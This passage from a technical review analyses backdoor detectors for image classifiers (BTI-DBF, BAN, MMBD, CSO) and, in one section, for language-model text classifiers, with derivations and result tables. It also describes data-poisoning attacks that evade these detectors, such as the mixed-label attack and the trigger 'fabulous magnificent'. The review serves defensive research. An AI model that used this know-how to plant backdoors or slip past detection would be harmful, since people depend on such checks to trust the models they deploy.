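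The penalty also needs careful tuning. In an example on CIFAR-10, the mask's size fell from 7,898 at $\lambda_1=0.7$ to 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.8, the activations outside the mask classified clean images better than those inside it, with a loss of 0.23 against 0.99, so the two parts were reversed. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the drop in size to choose a value of 0.75, which lies in the middle of it. A defender can at least see this drop without knowing anything about the trigger.

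### Activations that are silent on clean data

There is a second reason to want a penalty, and it concerns the inactive trigger units that fine-pruning relied on. Neither paper gives the following derivation, but it needs only the chain rule. Write $a_j(x)$ for activation $j$ on image $x$, $J$ for the BTI-DBF objective without a penalty, and $g_j(z)$ for the derivative of $L(S_b(z),y)$ with respect to the $j$-th entry of $z$. The weight $m_j$ enters the first loss only through the product $a_j m_j$, which contributes a factor of $a_j$. It enters the second only through $a_j(1-m_j)$, which contributes $-a_j$, and the minus sign in front of that loss cancels this one. Therefore

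$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_j}=\sum_{(x,y)}a_j(x)\,\Big[g_j\big(S_a(x)\odot m\big)+g_j\big(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)\big)\Big].$$

Each sample's contribution to the gradient for $m_j$ is proportional to activation $j$. If that activation is 0 on every clean sample, the gradient is 0 and $m_j$ keeps its initial value.

Suppose a network has two activations, one for an octagonal outline and one for the attacker's yellow square. The "stop" score is the first activation and the "speed limit" score is twice the second. A clean stop sign gives (3, 0), and the objective is

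$$J=\ln\big(1+e^{-3m_1}\big)-\ln\big(1+e^{-3(1-m_1)}\big),$$

which doesn't contain $m_2$. The slope for $m_1$ is between −1.64 and −1.09 over the whole range, so gradient descent raises $m_1$ to 1. Adding a penalty of $0.75\,(m_1+m_2)$ changes that slope to between −0.89 and −0.34, and $m_1$ still rises to 1. For $m_2$, the slope is now 0.75 instead of 0, so $m_2$ falls to 0.

| Starting value of $m_2$ | Final mask, no penalty | Final mask, with penalty |
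| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

With the mask (1, 0), the generator can change the second activation freely, for example by drawing a yellow square on the sign. With (1, 1), the square's activation counts as ordinary content, and the generator has to avoid changing it. BTI-DBF starts its masks at 0, so it treats silent units as suspect by default. This is right for a trigger unit, but a unit that serves a rare variant of a class, absent from the defender's samples, would also stay at 0. The penalty gives the same result from any starting point, and it doesn't separate these two kinds of unit either.

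Units that are exactly silent may be rare at this layer. In the example with different penalties, the mask's size was 8,188.6 out of 8,192 when $\lambda_1$ was 0. If that mask started at 0, no more than three of its values can have stayed there. (If it started near 1, the figure tells us nothing about silent units.)

A trigger unit that is faintly active on clean images does get a gradient, and its direction depends on the image's class. On a stop sign, slight activity in the yellow-square unit raises the wrong score, speed limit, so the gradient pushes the unit's mask weight down. On a genuine speed-limit sign, the same activity raises the right score, so the gradient pushes the weight up. A mask for all classes follows the sum of these pushes. Even small gradients can move the weight all the way to 1, because Adam, the optimizer that Xu, Liu and colleagues use, rescales them.

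### BAN: waking the silent units with noise

Wu and Wang had found that scaling a backdoored network's weights and biases to cause errors on clean images makes it assign many of those images to the target class. BAN looks for this effect instead of reconstructing a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the scaling can change each weight by at most 30%.

Results with the noise alone varied a lot from run to run, so Xu, Liu and colleagues combined it with the mask. They fit the mask with the size penalty on the undisturbed model, then run the disturbed model using only the activations outside the mask. If the disturbed model assigns most clean images to one class, they conclude that the model has a backdoor. In a test with a small fully connected network, the backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class. The clean model assigned 419, fewer than the 500 expected from an even split.

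In the two-activation example, suppose the noise raises the yellow-square activation on the clean stop sign from 0 to 1. With the mask (1, 0), the activations outside the mask are (0, 1), and the model predicts "speed limit" by 2 to 0. With the mask (1, 1), no activations remain outside it, so the noise doesn't affect the scores.

On the 60 clean and 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 models used in the reruns of FeatureRE and UNICORN, BAN found 290 of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. The repaired BTI-DBF found 260 and flagged 9 clean models, all VGG16 or DenseNet121. On two 200-class datasets with larger images, BAN classified all 60 models correctly. The original BTI-DBF found 10 of the 20 WaNet backdoors there, and the repaired version found 15.

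BAN used 1% of the training set, which the backdoored models had not been trained on. It took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, it took 19 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for BTI-DBF.

To remove the backdoor, Xu, Liu and colleagues retrain the model to classify clean images correctly with and without the noise. Average attack success over five attacks on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.2%, compared with 24.5% for BTI-DBF's unlearning, and clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. This repair doesn't use the mask, so its success is evidence that the noise is useful, not that feature masking is.

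## Class subspace orthogonalization, 2025: one mask for each class

BTI-DBF and BAN fit a single mask to clean samples of all classes. Yang and colleagues instead fit a separate mask to each class and use these masks to improve existing detectors. They call the method class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). They released the paper in December 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

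Most detectors that test whether a whole model is backdoored compute one number per class, such as the mask size in Neural Cleanse, and flag a class whose number is far from the others. The trigger affects this number only for the target class, but intrinsic features affect it for every class. If a clean class is unusually easy to recognize, its number can be as extreme as that of a backdoored class. This causes a false alarm in a clean model and can make the detector miss the target class in a backdoored one, because the target's number no longer stands out. Misses also become more likely when the attacker poisons few images, since the trigger then affects the number less.

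### MMBD: the widest margin a class can reach

The problem is easiest to see in a detector that makes no assumption about the form of the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for the image that the model would assign to class $c$ by the widest margin:

$$r_c=\max_{x}\ \Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $g_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before it is converted to a probability. The search starts from 30 images of random pixels and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images, and the image it finds needn't resemble anything. (The Wang cited here is a different person from the Wangs of Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE. Later papers write the method's name as MMBD.)

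Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have the largest margin because the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary features vary. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others. They give a short derivation for a linear model and a trigger added to the pixels. Suppose the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean stop sign, the score for "stop" is then at least $\tau$ higher than the score for "speed limit". With the trigger added, the score for "speed limit" must be at least $\tau$ higher than the score for "stop", so the trigger changes the difference between the two scores by at least $2\tau$.

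This is only a lower bound for the target class, and a clean class can exceed it. In a footnote, Wang and his co-authors acknowledge that a class whose features hardly vary can look almost exactly like a backdoor, and they call this an open problem.

To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is an outlier, MMBD fits a gamma distribution to the margins of the other $K-1$ classes and computes

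$$p=1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $H(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$. This is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ draws from the distribution would exceed $r_{\max}$. The detector reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, $r_{\max}$ has to be in the top 0.6% of the fitted distribution.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, MMBD found between 77% and 100% of the backdoors, depending on the attack, and a scan took 27 seconds. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 100 clean models across four datasets. Weak attacks were harder to detect. When the label-consistent attack poisoned 1.5% of the training set, the trigger worked 65% of the time and MMBD found 6 of 10 backdoors. At 25% poisoning, it found all 10. MMBD may also be weaker on traffic signs. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that MMBD identified the target class between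 0 and 50% of the time on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, even at a poisoning rate of 20%.

### What remains after excluding a class's own features

Yang and colleagues explain their remedy with a linear classifier, in which a class's score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the class's weight for it. They use the highest score a class can reach instead of the margin. They allow only input vectors of length 1, because otherwise the score could grow without limit. The highest score is then the length of the class's weight vector.

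An invented example has three activations, with weights (3, 0, 0) for a clean class and (0, 2, 1) for a target class. The third activation responds only to the trigger.

| | Clean class | Target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Highest score | 3 | $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx 2.24$ |
| Highest score without the class's own features | 0 | 1 |

A detector that picks the class with the highest score would pick the clean class. If the search cannot use the features of the class it is testing, it must ignore the first activation for the clean class and the second for the target class. The clean class can then reach only 0, while the target class still reaches 1 through the trigger.

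The general version relies on the fact that in some linear classifiers, such as support vector machines, the weight vector for a class is a combination of that class's training samples. An input orthogonal to all those samples (its dot product with each is 0) therefore scores 0 for that class. The target class is the exception because its training samples include triggered images from other classes.

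This works only if the triggered images lie outside the span of the target class's clean images, so that no combination of the clean images reproduces them. Yang and her co-authors consider this assumption reasonable, but it can fail when there are many clean images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values and each class has 5,000 training images, so one class's images could easily span the whole space, leaving no direction to search. The actual method avoids this by using few clean images and a penalty instead of a strict ban.

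### The masks and the penalty

For each class $c$, the defender fits a mask $v_c$ to a small set $D_c$ of clean images of that class:

$$\min_{v_c\in[0,1]^d}\ \sum_{x\in D_c}\Big[L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot v_c),\,c\big)-L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-v_c)),\,c\big)\Big].$$

This is the BTI-DBF objective restricted to one class, again without a penalty on the mask's size.

The second step measures how much a candidate input $z$ resembles class $t$:

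$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle S_a(z),\,v_t\odot S_a(x)\rangle}{\lVert S_a(z)\rVert\,\lVert v_t\odot S_a(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the activations of $z$ and the masked activations of a clean image, which is 0 if they are orthogonal. Rectification replaces negative values with 0, so activations opposite to those of the class count the same as orthogonal ones. $C_t$ is the average rectified cosine similarity.

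As with BTI-DBF, the mask for the target class can include trigger units that are faintly active on clean images. The penalty limits the harm because it uses the masked activations, not just the mask. Suppose a clean speed-limit sign activates the digit unit at 3 and the yellow-square unit at 0.1, and both units have a mask weight of 1. An input that activates only the yellow-square unit then has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the clean sign, so the penalty barely discourages the search from using the trigger.

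In MMBD-CSO, the version of MMBD with this penalty, the search minimizes

$$J_t(z)=-\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\ne t}g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\,C_t(z).$$

The detector then compares the margins as before, without the penalty term. In the linear example, the similarity of an input of length 1 to the clean class is its first activation. If $\lambda$ is above 3, the penalty for using that activation outweighs the gain of 3, so the clean class's best score is 0. For the target class, any $\lambda$ above 2 leaves only the trigger. If $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3, the penalty removes the target class's ordinary features but not those of the clean class. The clean class would then score 3 and the target class 1, which is worse than having no penalty.

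Rectification matters for a similar reason. Without it, at $\lambda=5$, the search would mostly make the second activation negative, and the trigger's activation would be only 0.32 instead of 1. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing rectification lowered detection of a patch backdoor from 96% to 70%. The layer Yang and colleagues used must sometimes have negative activations, since the cosine similarity couldn't otherwise fall below 0.

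### Adding the penalty to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED

PT-RED, from Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), looks for triggers that slightly change pixel values. For every ordered pair of classes $(s, t)$, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to images of class $s$, makes the model classify most of them as $t$. It then tests whether one pair needs an unusually small pattern, allowing for pairs that the model naturally confuses. A backdoored pair should need only a small pattern because the attacker's faint trigger already works. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PT-RED found at least 93% of the additive triggers but at most 23% of the patches, which replace pixels.

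For both PT-RED and Neural Cleanse, Yang and colleagues apply the penalty to the altered images. Write $x'$ for a clean image with the candidate trigger applied. The search minimizes

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_x C_t(x'),$$

and Neural Cleanse keeps its term for the size of the pixel mask.

| Detector | What the search varies | Sign of a backdoor | $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
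| MMBD | a whole image | unusually large margin | 400 |
| Neural Cleanse | a pixel mask and a pattern | unusually small pixel mask | 0.01 |
| PT-RED | a pattern added to images of one class | unusually small pattern | 0.1 |

Yang and her co-authors set each $\lambda$ so that the penalty and the detector's own objective have roughly equal weight. In Neural Cleanse, the penalty should discourage solutions such as the antler for "deer". The optimizer then needs another way to reach the class, which should require a larger mask unless there is a backdoor.

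### Detection at low poisoning rates

The experiments used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models with random target classes for each attack, and ten clean models for each dataset. They ran every detector five times on each model with different random seeds. Each percentage below therefore comes from 50 trials but only ten models, so a single model could account for a ten-point difference.

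They also chose the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of roughly 90%. The poisoning rate was 0.1% for the all-to-one patch on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% to 20% in the original Neural Cleanse tests. The CSO versions used ten clean images per class, except that PT-RED used 100 on CIFAR-10, both with and without the penalty.

The next table gives the percentage of backdoors found without and with the penalty, averaged over the attacks in each group. The "seven-to-one" attacks have seven source classes.

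| Dataset and attacks | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MMBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 all-to-one | 55.3 → 68.8 | 45.0 → 56.0 | 72.0 → 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 11 one-to-one | 43.5 → 59.5 | 55.8 → 62.7 | 27.3 → 70.0 |
| GTSRB, 8 all-to-one | 64.0 → 73.3 | 59.5 → 70.0 | 64.0 → 82.5 |
| GTSRB, 8 seven-to-one | 49.8 → 64.5 | 32.0 → 48.5 | 46.0 → 78.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 7 all-to-one | 57.7 → 63.7 | 43.4 → 60.9 | 68.6 → 82.0 |
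| TinyImageNet, 8 seven-to-one | 63.5 → 74.3 | 56.3 → 69.0 | 45.0 → 75.0 |

The false alarm rates, as percentages of trials on clean models, mostly fell too.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MMBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 → 30 | 38 → 28 | 14 → 4 |
| GTSRB | 38 → 26 | 58 → 34 | 24 → 14 |
| TinyImageNet | 90 → 72 | 0 → 0 | 22 → 12 |

The gains were consistent. The penalty lowered detection in only eight of 150 combinations of detector, dataset and attack, and never by more than six points. It lowered MMBD's detection once, from 90% to 88%. Miller and Kesidis helped develop both MMBD and PT-RED, so poorly tuned baselines are less of a concern than in many comparisons. MMBD-CSO performed best overall and usually beat UNICORN and BTI-DBF.

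MMBD's large gains come partly from extra information, since the original uses no clean images and MMBD-CSO uses ten per class. Neural Cleanse is a better measure of the penalty's contribution because it used the same ten clean images per class with and without the penalty. Its average gains were smaller, between 6 and 16 points.

Even with the penalty, Neural Cleanse isn't usable on TinyImageNet, where it flagged clean models in 72% of trials. Yang and colleagues used one network architecture for most patch-like triggers and another for WaNet, input-aware and BppAttack triggers, but they report only one false alarm rate per dataset for each detector, rather than one for each architecture.

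Results for MMBD on individual CIFAR-10 attacks vary widely. The last column is for a new attack, described below.

| Trigger | All-to-one | One-to-one | One-to-one, mixed-label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 82 → 92 | 66 → 96 | 40 → 70 |
| Chessboard | 100 → 100 | 32 → 78 | 0 → 66 |
| One pixel | 100 → 100 | 68 → 100 | 20 → 94 |
| Blended patch | 98 → 100 | 52 → 84 | 12 → 78 |
| WaNet | 90 → 88 | 0 → 20 | – |
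| Input-aware | 76 → 84 | 10 → 48 | – |
| Bpp | 0 → 36 | 0 → 36 | – |
| Label-consistent | 30 → 76 | – | – |

The chessboard trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The "blended" trigger is a 3×3 patch mixed in at 20%, so this row doesn't cover the image-wide blended triggers that caused trouble for BTI-DBF.

MMBD-CSO still missed most one-to-one WaNet and Bpp backdoors, partly because the poisoning rates were low. When Yang and colleagues raised the rate to 10% for four all-to-one attacks, MMBD-CSO found 96% of the WaNet backdoors (compared with 98% for MMBD without the penalty), 96% of the input-aware ones (88%), all of the label-consistent ones (78%) and 88% of the Bpp ones (66%). The penalty therefore helps most when the backdoor is weak, and it makes no real difference for a strong WaNet backdoor.

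Detection rates were lower on other networks. The penalty raised detection of the patch from 68% to 92% on VGG-16 and from 42% to 78% on a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues also tested three more clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The penalty raised detection from 16% to 56% for Narcissus and from 76% to 94% for a trigger that imitates reflections. Detection of the third attack, which uses a wave pattern, was 100% with or without the penalty.

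### The mixed-label attack

A one-to-one backdoor is easier to discover by accident when its trigger also works on images from unintended classes, an effect called collateral damage. In the CIFAR-10 models with a one-to-one patch, the trigger sent 54% of images from unintended classes to the target class.

To reduce this share, Yang and colleagues add the trigger to some images of the other classes and keep their correct labels. In the stop-sign example, the attacker would paste the yellow square on a few yield signs and still label them "yield". The model then has to learn that the square changes the label only on stop signs. The attacker only needs to be able to add images to the training set, and does not need to control training.

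The attacker added the patch to 100 CIFAR-10 images and mislabelled only 50 of them. Collateral damage fell from 54% to 25%, the attack success rate stayed at 92%, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

The attack is also harder to detect. MMBD-CSO's detection rate for the patch fell from 96% to 70%, and MMBD's fell from 66% to 40%. A plausible reason is that the trigger now works only with the content of the source class. That content also raises the source class's score, which narrows the margin MMBD measures.

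An attacker can go further by adding more correctly labelled images. The next table keeps the number of mislabelled images at 50.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success (%) | 92 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 89 |
| Collateral damage (%) | 54 | 29 | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| Backdoors found by MMBD-CSO (%) | 96 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 46 |

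With 150 such images, the attack still succeeds 89% of the time and MMBD-CSO finds fewer than half of the backdoors. On larger networks, 50 images are enough to keep detection below half. MMBD-CSO found 36% of the mixed-label patches on VGG-16 and 20% on the vision transformer, while MMBD found none on either. On the other datasets, MMBD-CSO did worst on the seven-to-one chessboard, detecting 44% on GTSRB and 30% on TinyImageNet. It still does better than MMBD in all these cases, but an attacker who needs only one source class has an easy way to evade it.

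### Layer, penalty weight and number of clean images

Yang and colleagues varied the settings of MMBD-CSO on CIFAR-10, one at a time. The first results column gives the percentage of trials in which the detector classified a clean model as clean.

| Setting | Clean models passed | Patch found | Mixed-label patch found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split at the 9th layer | 88 | 74 | 56 |
| Split at the 13th layer | 96 | 88 | 64 |
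| $\lambda=100$ | 84 | 70 | 44 |
| $\lambda=200$ | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| $\lambda=800$ | 90 | 96 | 68 |
| 1 clean image per class | 70 | 84 | 44 |
| 5 clean images per class | 92 | 96 | 68 |
| 100 clean images per class | 100 | 96 | 72 |
| Default: last convolutional layer, $\lambda=400$, 10 images | 96 | 96 | 70 |

Later layers work better, as they did for FeatureRE and BTI-DBF. The penalty weight $\lambda$ can vary by a factor of four without much effect, but at 100 the results are close to those of MMBD with no penalty. This tolerance helps because a defender with a single suspicious model can't tune $\lambda$ on known backdoors.

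Five images per class work nearly as well as ten. One image is too few, because the detector then flags clean models in 30% of trials, about twice as often as MMBD does with no images. With 30% of the images mislabelled, MMBD-CSO still found 90% of the patch backdoors and 66% of the mixed-label ones, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. A single mask for all classes found fewer backdoors than a separate mask for each class.

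### Do trigger and intrinsic features separate?

The method depends on the trigger not looking like the target class. If the two look alike, the penalty suppresses the trigger too. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) presents this as a constraint on the attacker, who shouldn't put cat-like features in an evasive trigger that turns "dog" into "cat".

Yang and colleagues used the penalty's average rectified cosine similarity to measure the overlap in backdoored CIFAR-10 models. They compared three kinds of image with clean images of the target class, using the last convolutional layer and the target class's mask.

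| Trigger | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Genuine target images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

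They emphasize that triggered images always resemble the target class less than genuine target images do, with an overlap of 0.32 against 0.56 for the patch, for example. Comparing triggered images with the first column is more informative because it shows what the trigger changes. For the first six triggers, the overlap stays the same or falls slightly, so these triggers send images to the target class without adding its ordinary features. For the input-aware and Bpp triggers, the overlap more than doubles. With the Bpp trigger it reaches 0.63, against 0.73 for genuine target images.

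The assumption therefore fits most of the attacks but not these two. Detection roughly follows this pattern, since Bpp was the hardest all-to-one attack to detect on CIFAR-10. Factors other than overlap also matter, because MMBD-CSO detected 84% of input-aware backdoors and 76% of label-consistent ones, even though the label-consistent trigger has one of the lowest overlaps.

The next table covers attacks designed to reduce the difference between triggered and clean images, or between the trigger and the target class. The last two columns give the percentage of backdoors found.

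| Attack | What it aims at | MMBD | MMBD-CSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive-Blend | less separation between the activations of clean and triggered images | not reported | 98 |
| Bypass | activations of triggered images that a second network can't tell from clean ones | 0 | 40 |
| DRUPE | activations of triggered images that are spread out among the clean ones | 4 | 60 |
| Adaptive-Blend-2 | a trigger made of target-class features | not reported | 90 to 100 |

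Adaptive-Blend is the attack called Adap-Blended in the BTI-DBF tests. MMBD-CSO detects it well, but there is no figure for MMBD, so it isn't clear whether the penalty is the reason. The penalty clearly helps against Bypass and DRUPE, but MMBD-CSO still misses 60% of the Bypass backdoors and 40% of the DRUPE backdoors. The DRUPE attack planted its backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and the detectors tested traffic-sign classifiers built on that encoder.

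Yang and colleagues designed the Adaptive-Blend-2 attack specifically against CSO. The target class is "dog", and the trigger comes from a 16×16 picture of a dog's face. For each poisoned image, the attacker cuts a random 8×8 piece out of the picture and blends it into the image. With a blend ratio of 0.2, the overlap with the target class was 0.40, and MMBD-CSO found every backdoor. With a ratio of 0.8, the overlap was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between genuine dog images, and MMBD-CSO still found 90% of the backdoors.

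This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that the penalty should suppress such a trigger. Perhaps the network learned something about the pasted piece that real dogs lack, such as its sharp edges. The test may also have been too easy. The patches covered only 64 pixels, whereas EX-RAY began to miss backdoors with dog patches only at 160 pixels. "Dog" was also the only target class.

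### The same penalty for language models

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to large language models that classify text, for example by answering whether a review is positive or negative. Three of its four authors wrote the 2025 paper. The main trigger is the phrase "Tell me seriously.", which the attacker appends to a review.

Intrinsic features are an even bigger problem in text than in images. In one backdoored model, Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single words and word fragments by how strongly each pushed reviews towards "positive". "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th.

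The new penalty looks at how the candidate trigger changes the activations. Write $\phi(x)$ for the model's activations on a text $x$ and $\phi(x{+}z)$ for those after appending the trigger $z$. The penalty is the average of

$$\cos\big(\phi(x{+}z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

over texts $x$ from other classes and $x'$ from the candidate target class. It is high if the trigger moves a text in the direction of genuine examples of that class. The formula contains no feature mask, so its results support the idea of penalizing intrinsic features but not the use of class-dependent masks.

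On a seven-topic task with Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, a word-by-word search with the penalty found 9 or 10 of 10 backdoors for each attack and flagged 1 of 10 clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all the clean models and never identified the correct target class. The search with the penalty also recovered most of the trigger phrase. It took about 1,400 minutes on a smaller model, while a faster version that only detects backdoors took 20 minutes.

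Li and her co-authors also tested triggers that contain features of the target class. With "magnificent" as the trigger and "positive" as the target class, the two versions found 10 and 8 of the 10 backdoors. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, neither version found any, although the trigger worked every time.

They point out that this attack has drawbacks. Other positive words also worked as triggers in those models, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. A filter that removes out-of-place words also stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 4%. But that filter works on inputs after the model is deployed, and a defender who relied only on post-training detection would have approved all ten models.

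## Global and class-dependent masks compared

Yang and colleagues write that their class-dependent masks outperform four earlier methods that they describe as using global masks: DBD, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. Of these four, they tested only UNICORN and BTI-DBF, and only BTI-DBF fits a single mask to all classes.

### The meaning of "global"

A mask is strictly global if the defender fits it once to clean samples from all classes together. BTI-DBF fits its mask this way, while DBD has no feature mask.

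The masks in FeatureRE and UNICORN depend on the candidate target class, but they only separate the trigger from everything else, which they leave undivided.

Yang and colleagues are right that FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF are all global if the word is used loosely, to mean that a method doesn't separate the ordinary features of one class from those of another. "Global" then describes what a mask marks rather than how many masks there are. The introduction to their paper confusingly groups the three as methods that compute a statistic for each class. That is true of FeatureRE and UNICORN, but Xu and colleagues designed BTI-DBF specifically to avoid scanning the classes.

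The table sorts the methods by the three questions from the first section. The last column gives the number of fits for a model with 10 classes and for one with 43.

| Method | Mask over | Marks | Samples | Fits, 10 / 43 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | channels of one layer | ordinary content | clean images of all classes | 1 / 1 |
| ANP, RNP, MNP, invertible masks | channels | ordinary content | clean images of all classes | 1 / 1 |
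| Neural Cleanse, TABOR | pixels | trigger | images of other classes, pushed into one candidate class | 10 / 43 |
| Harikumar and colleagues' search | pixels | trigger | images of all classes, pushed into any single class | 1 / 1 |
| EX-RAY | channels of one layer | what separates two sets of images | a pair of classes, or clean and triggered images | 2 per inverted trigger |
| DBD | – | – | – | 0 |
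| Cognitive Distillation | pixels | whatever determines the output | one image | 1 per image |
| TrojanDec, BackdoorIDS | pixels | nothing in particular (fixed or random covering) | one image | 0 |
| FeatureRE | activations | trigger | images of one source class, pushed into one candidate class | 90 / 1,806 |
| UNICORN | a learned image space, and activations | trigger | clean images, pushed into one candidate class | 10 / 43 |
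| BTI-DBF, BAN | activations | ordinary content | clean images of all classes | 1 / 1 |
| CSO | activations | ordinary content | clean images of one class | 10 / 43 |

The counts for FeatureRE follow its published algorithm. Xu and colleagues count one search per class for such methods, which would give FeatureRE counts of 10 and 43. NC-CSO also fits a Neural Cleanse pixel mask for each class, so it needs 20 and 86 fits in total.

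CSO is the only method in the table that fits a mask for ordinary content to a single class. EX-RAY comes closest, with masks for the features that separate two classes. Comparing global and class-dependent masks for ordinary content therefore mainly means comparing BTI-DBF or BAN with CSO.

The number of fits is a poor guide to running time. Ten class masks with ten images each use the same 100 images as one global mask, so a pass through the data takes about as long. A single FeatureRE fit, by contrast, trains a U-Net for up to 400 rounds. Yang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the CSO versions take only modestly longer than the detectors they modify.

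### One detector with both kinds of mask

In one direct comparison, Yang and colleagues ran MMBD-CSO on CIFAR-10 models, first with a separate mask for each class and then with a single mask for all classes. The table also includes their results for MMBD without the CSO penalty, which steers the search away from a class's ordinary features. In the mixed-label attack, the attacker also adds correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. All values are percentages of trials.

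| | MMBD, no penalty | Penalty with global mask | Penalty with class masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean models passed | 86 | 98 | 96 |
| Patch backdoors found | 66 | 88 | 96 |
| Mixed-label patch backdoors found | 40 | 36 | 70 |

On the ordinary patch, the global mask alone gives 22 of the 30 points that MMBD-CSO gains over MMBD. It also removes most of the false alarms. On the mixed-label patch, the global mask gives no improvement, and the whole gain depends on the class masks.

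These must be one-to-one attacks, although the paper's appendix describes them as all-to-one. The main text describes the same ablations as one-to-one, and the results for class masks (96% and 70%) match the one-to-one table rather than the all-to-one table, which lists 92% for the patch. A mixed-label attack also needs some classes on which the trigger shouldn't work, which an all-to-one attack doesn't have.

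With five runs on each of ten models, the eight-point difference on the ordinary patch amounts to four trials, fewer than were run on a single model. The global mask's two-point lead on clean models amounts to one trial. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The 34-point difference on the mixed-label patch is 17 trials. Assuming that both versions ran on the same ten models, at least four models must have done worse with the global mask, since each model accounts for at most five trials. If four did worse and six didn't change, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, which isn't strong evidence. If eight did worse and none did better, the p-value would be 0.008. Yang and colleagues don't give results by model, so either is possible. The effect is probably real, but the evidence comes from only one trigger, one dataset and one network.

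They also don't explain why the mask matters so much more for the mixed-label attack. Perhaps a global mask penalizes features that the trigger needs. Suppose a clean speed-limit sign activates a digit unit at 3 and, because of its red border, a red-face unit at 1. The red-face unit raises the score for "stop", so a mask fitted only to speed-limit signs should drop it. A global mask keeps the unit because it helps classify stop signs.

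In a mixed-label model, the yellow square changes the answer only on stop signs, so the search may have to activate the red-face unit along with the yellow-square unit, say at 2 each. The cosine similarity between this input and the clean speed-limit sign is 0 with the class mask but 0.22 with the global mask, so the global mask makes the search less likely to find the trigger. An ordinary backdoor needs only the yellow-square unit, and the similarity is 0 with either mask. This would produce the pattern in the table, but the numbers in this example are invented and nobody has checked whether real models behave this way.

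### What the ablation leaves out

Even with a global mask $v$, the penalty depends on the class, because the penalty for class $t$ compares a candidate input with $v\odot S_a(x)$, where $x$ runs over clean images of class $t$. The ablation therefore compares two class-dependent penalties, one with a class-dependent mask and one with a global mask.

The comparison with a global mask may be close to a comparison with no mask. If the weights in MMBD-CSO's global mask all went to 1, as nearly happened with BTI-DBF's masks in the BAN experiments, the middle column of the table shows roughly what the penalty achieves with unmasked activations. Yang and colleagues report neither the size of this mask nor a run with every weight set to 1.

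The paper also doesn't report choosing a new penalty weight $\lambda$ for the global mask. A mask that keeps different activations changes the typical cosine similarity, so the same $\lambda$ may be too high or too low. With class masks, lowering $\lambda$ to 100 had reduced performance on the mixed-label patch by 26 points. A badly chosen weight could therefore account for a large part of the 34 points.

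Other details of the method matter about as much as the mask. Without rectification, MMBD-CSO found fewer of the ordinary patches than with the global mask, and only 32% of the mixed-label ones. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with the same penalty and class masks that maximizes the candidate class's score instead of its margin over the other classes. It found only 46% of the mixed-label patches, and averaged 59% over all 11 one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% for MMBD-CSO.

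### Against UNICORN and BTI-DBF

The comparison with older methods covers many more attacks, but the methods differ in nearly everything, including how they use their masks.

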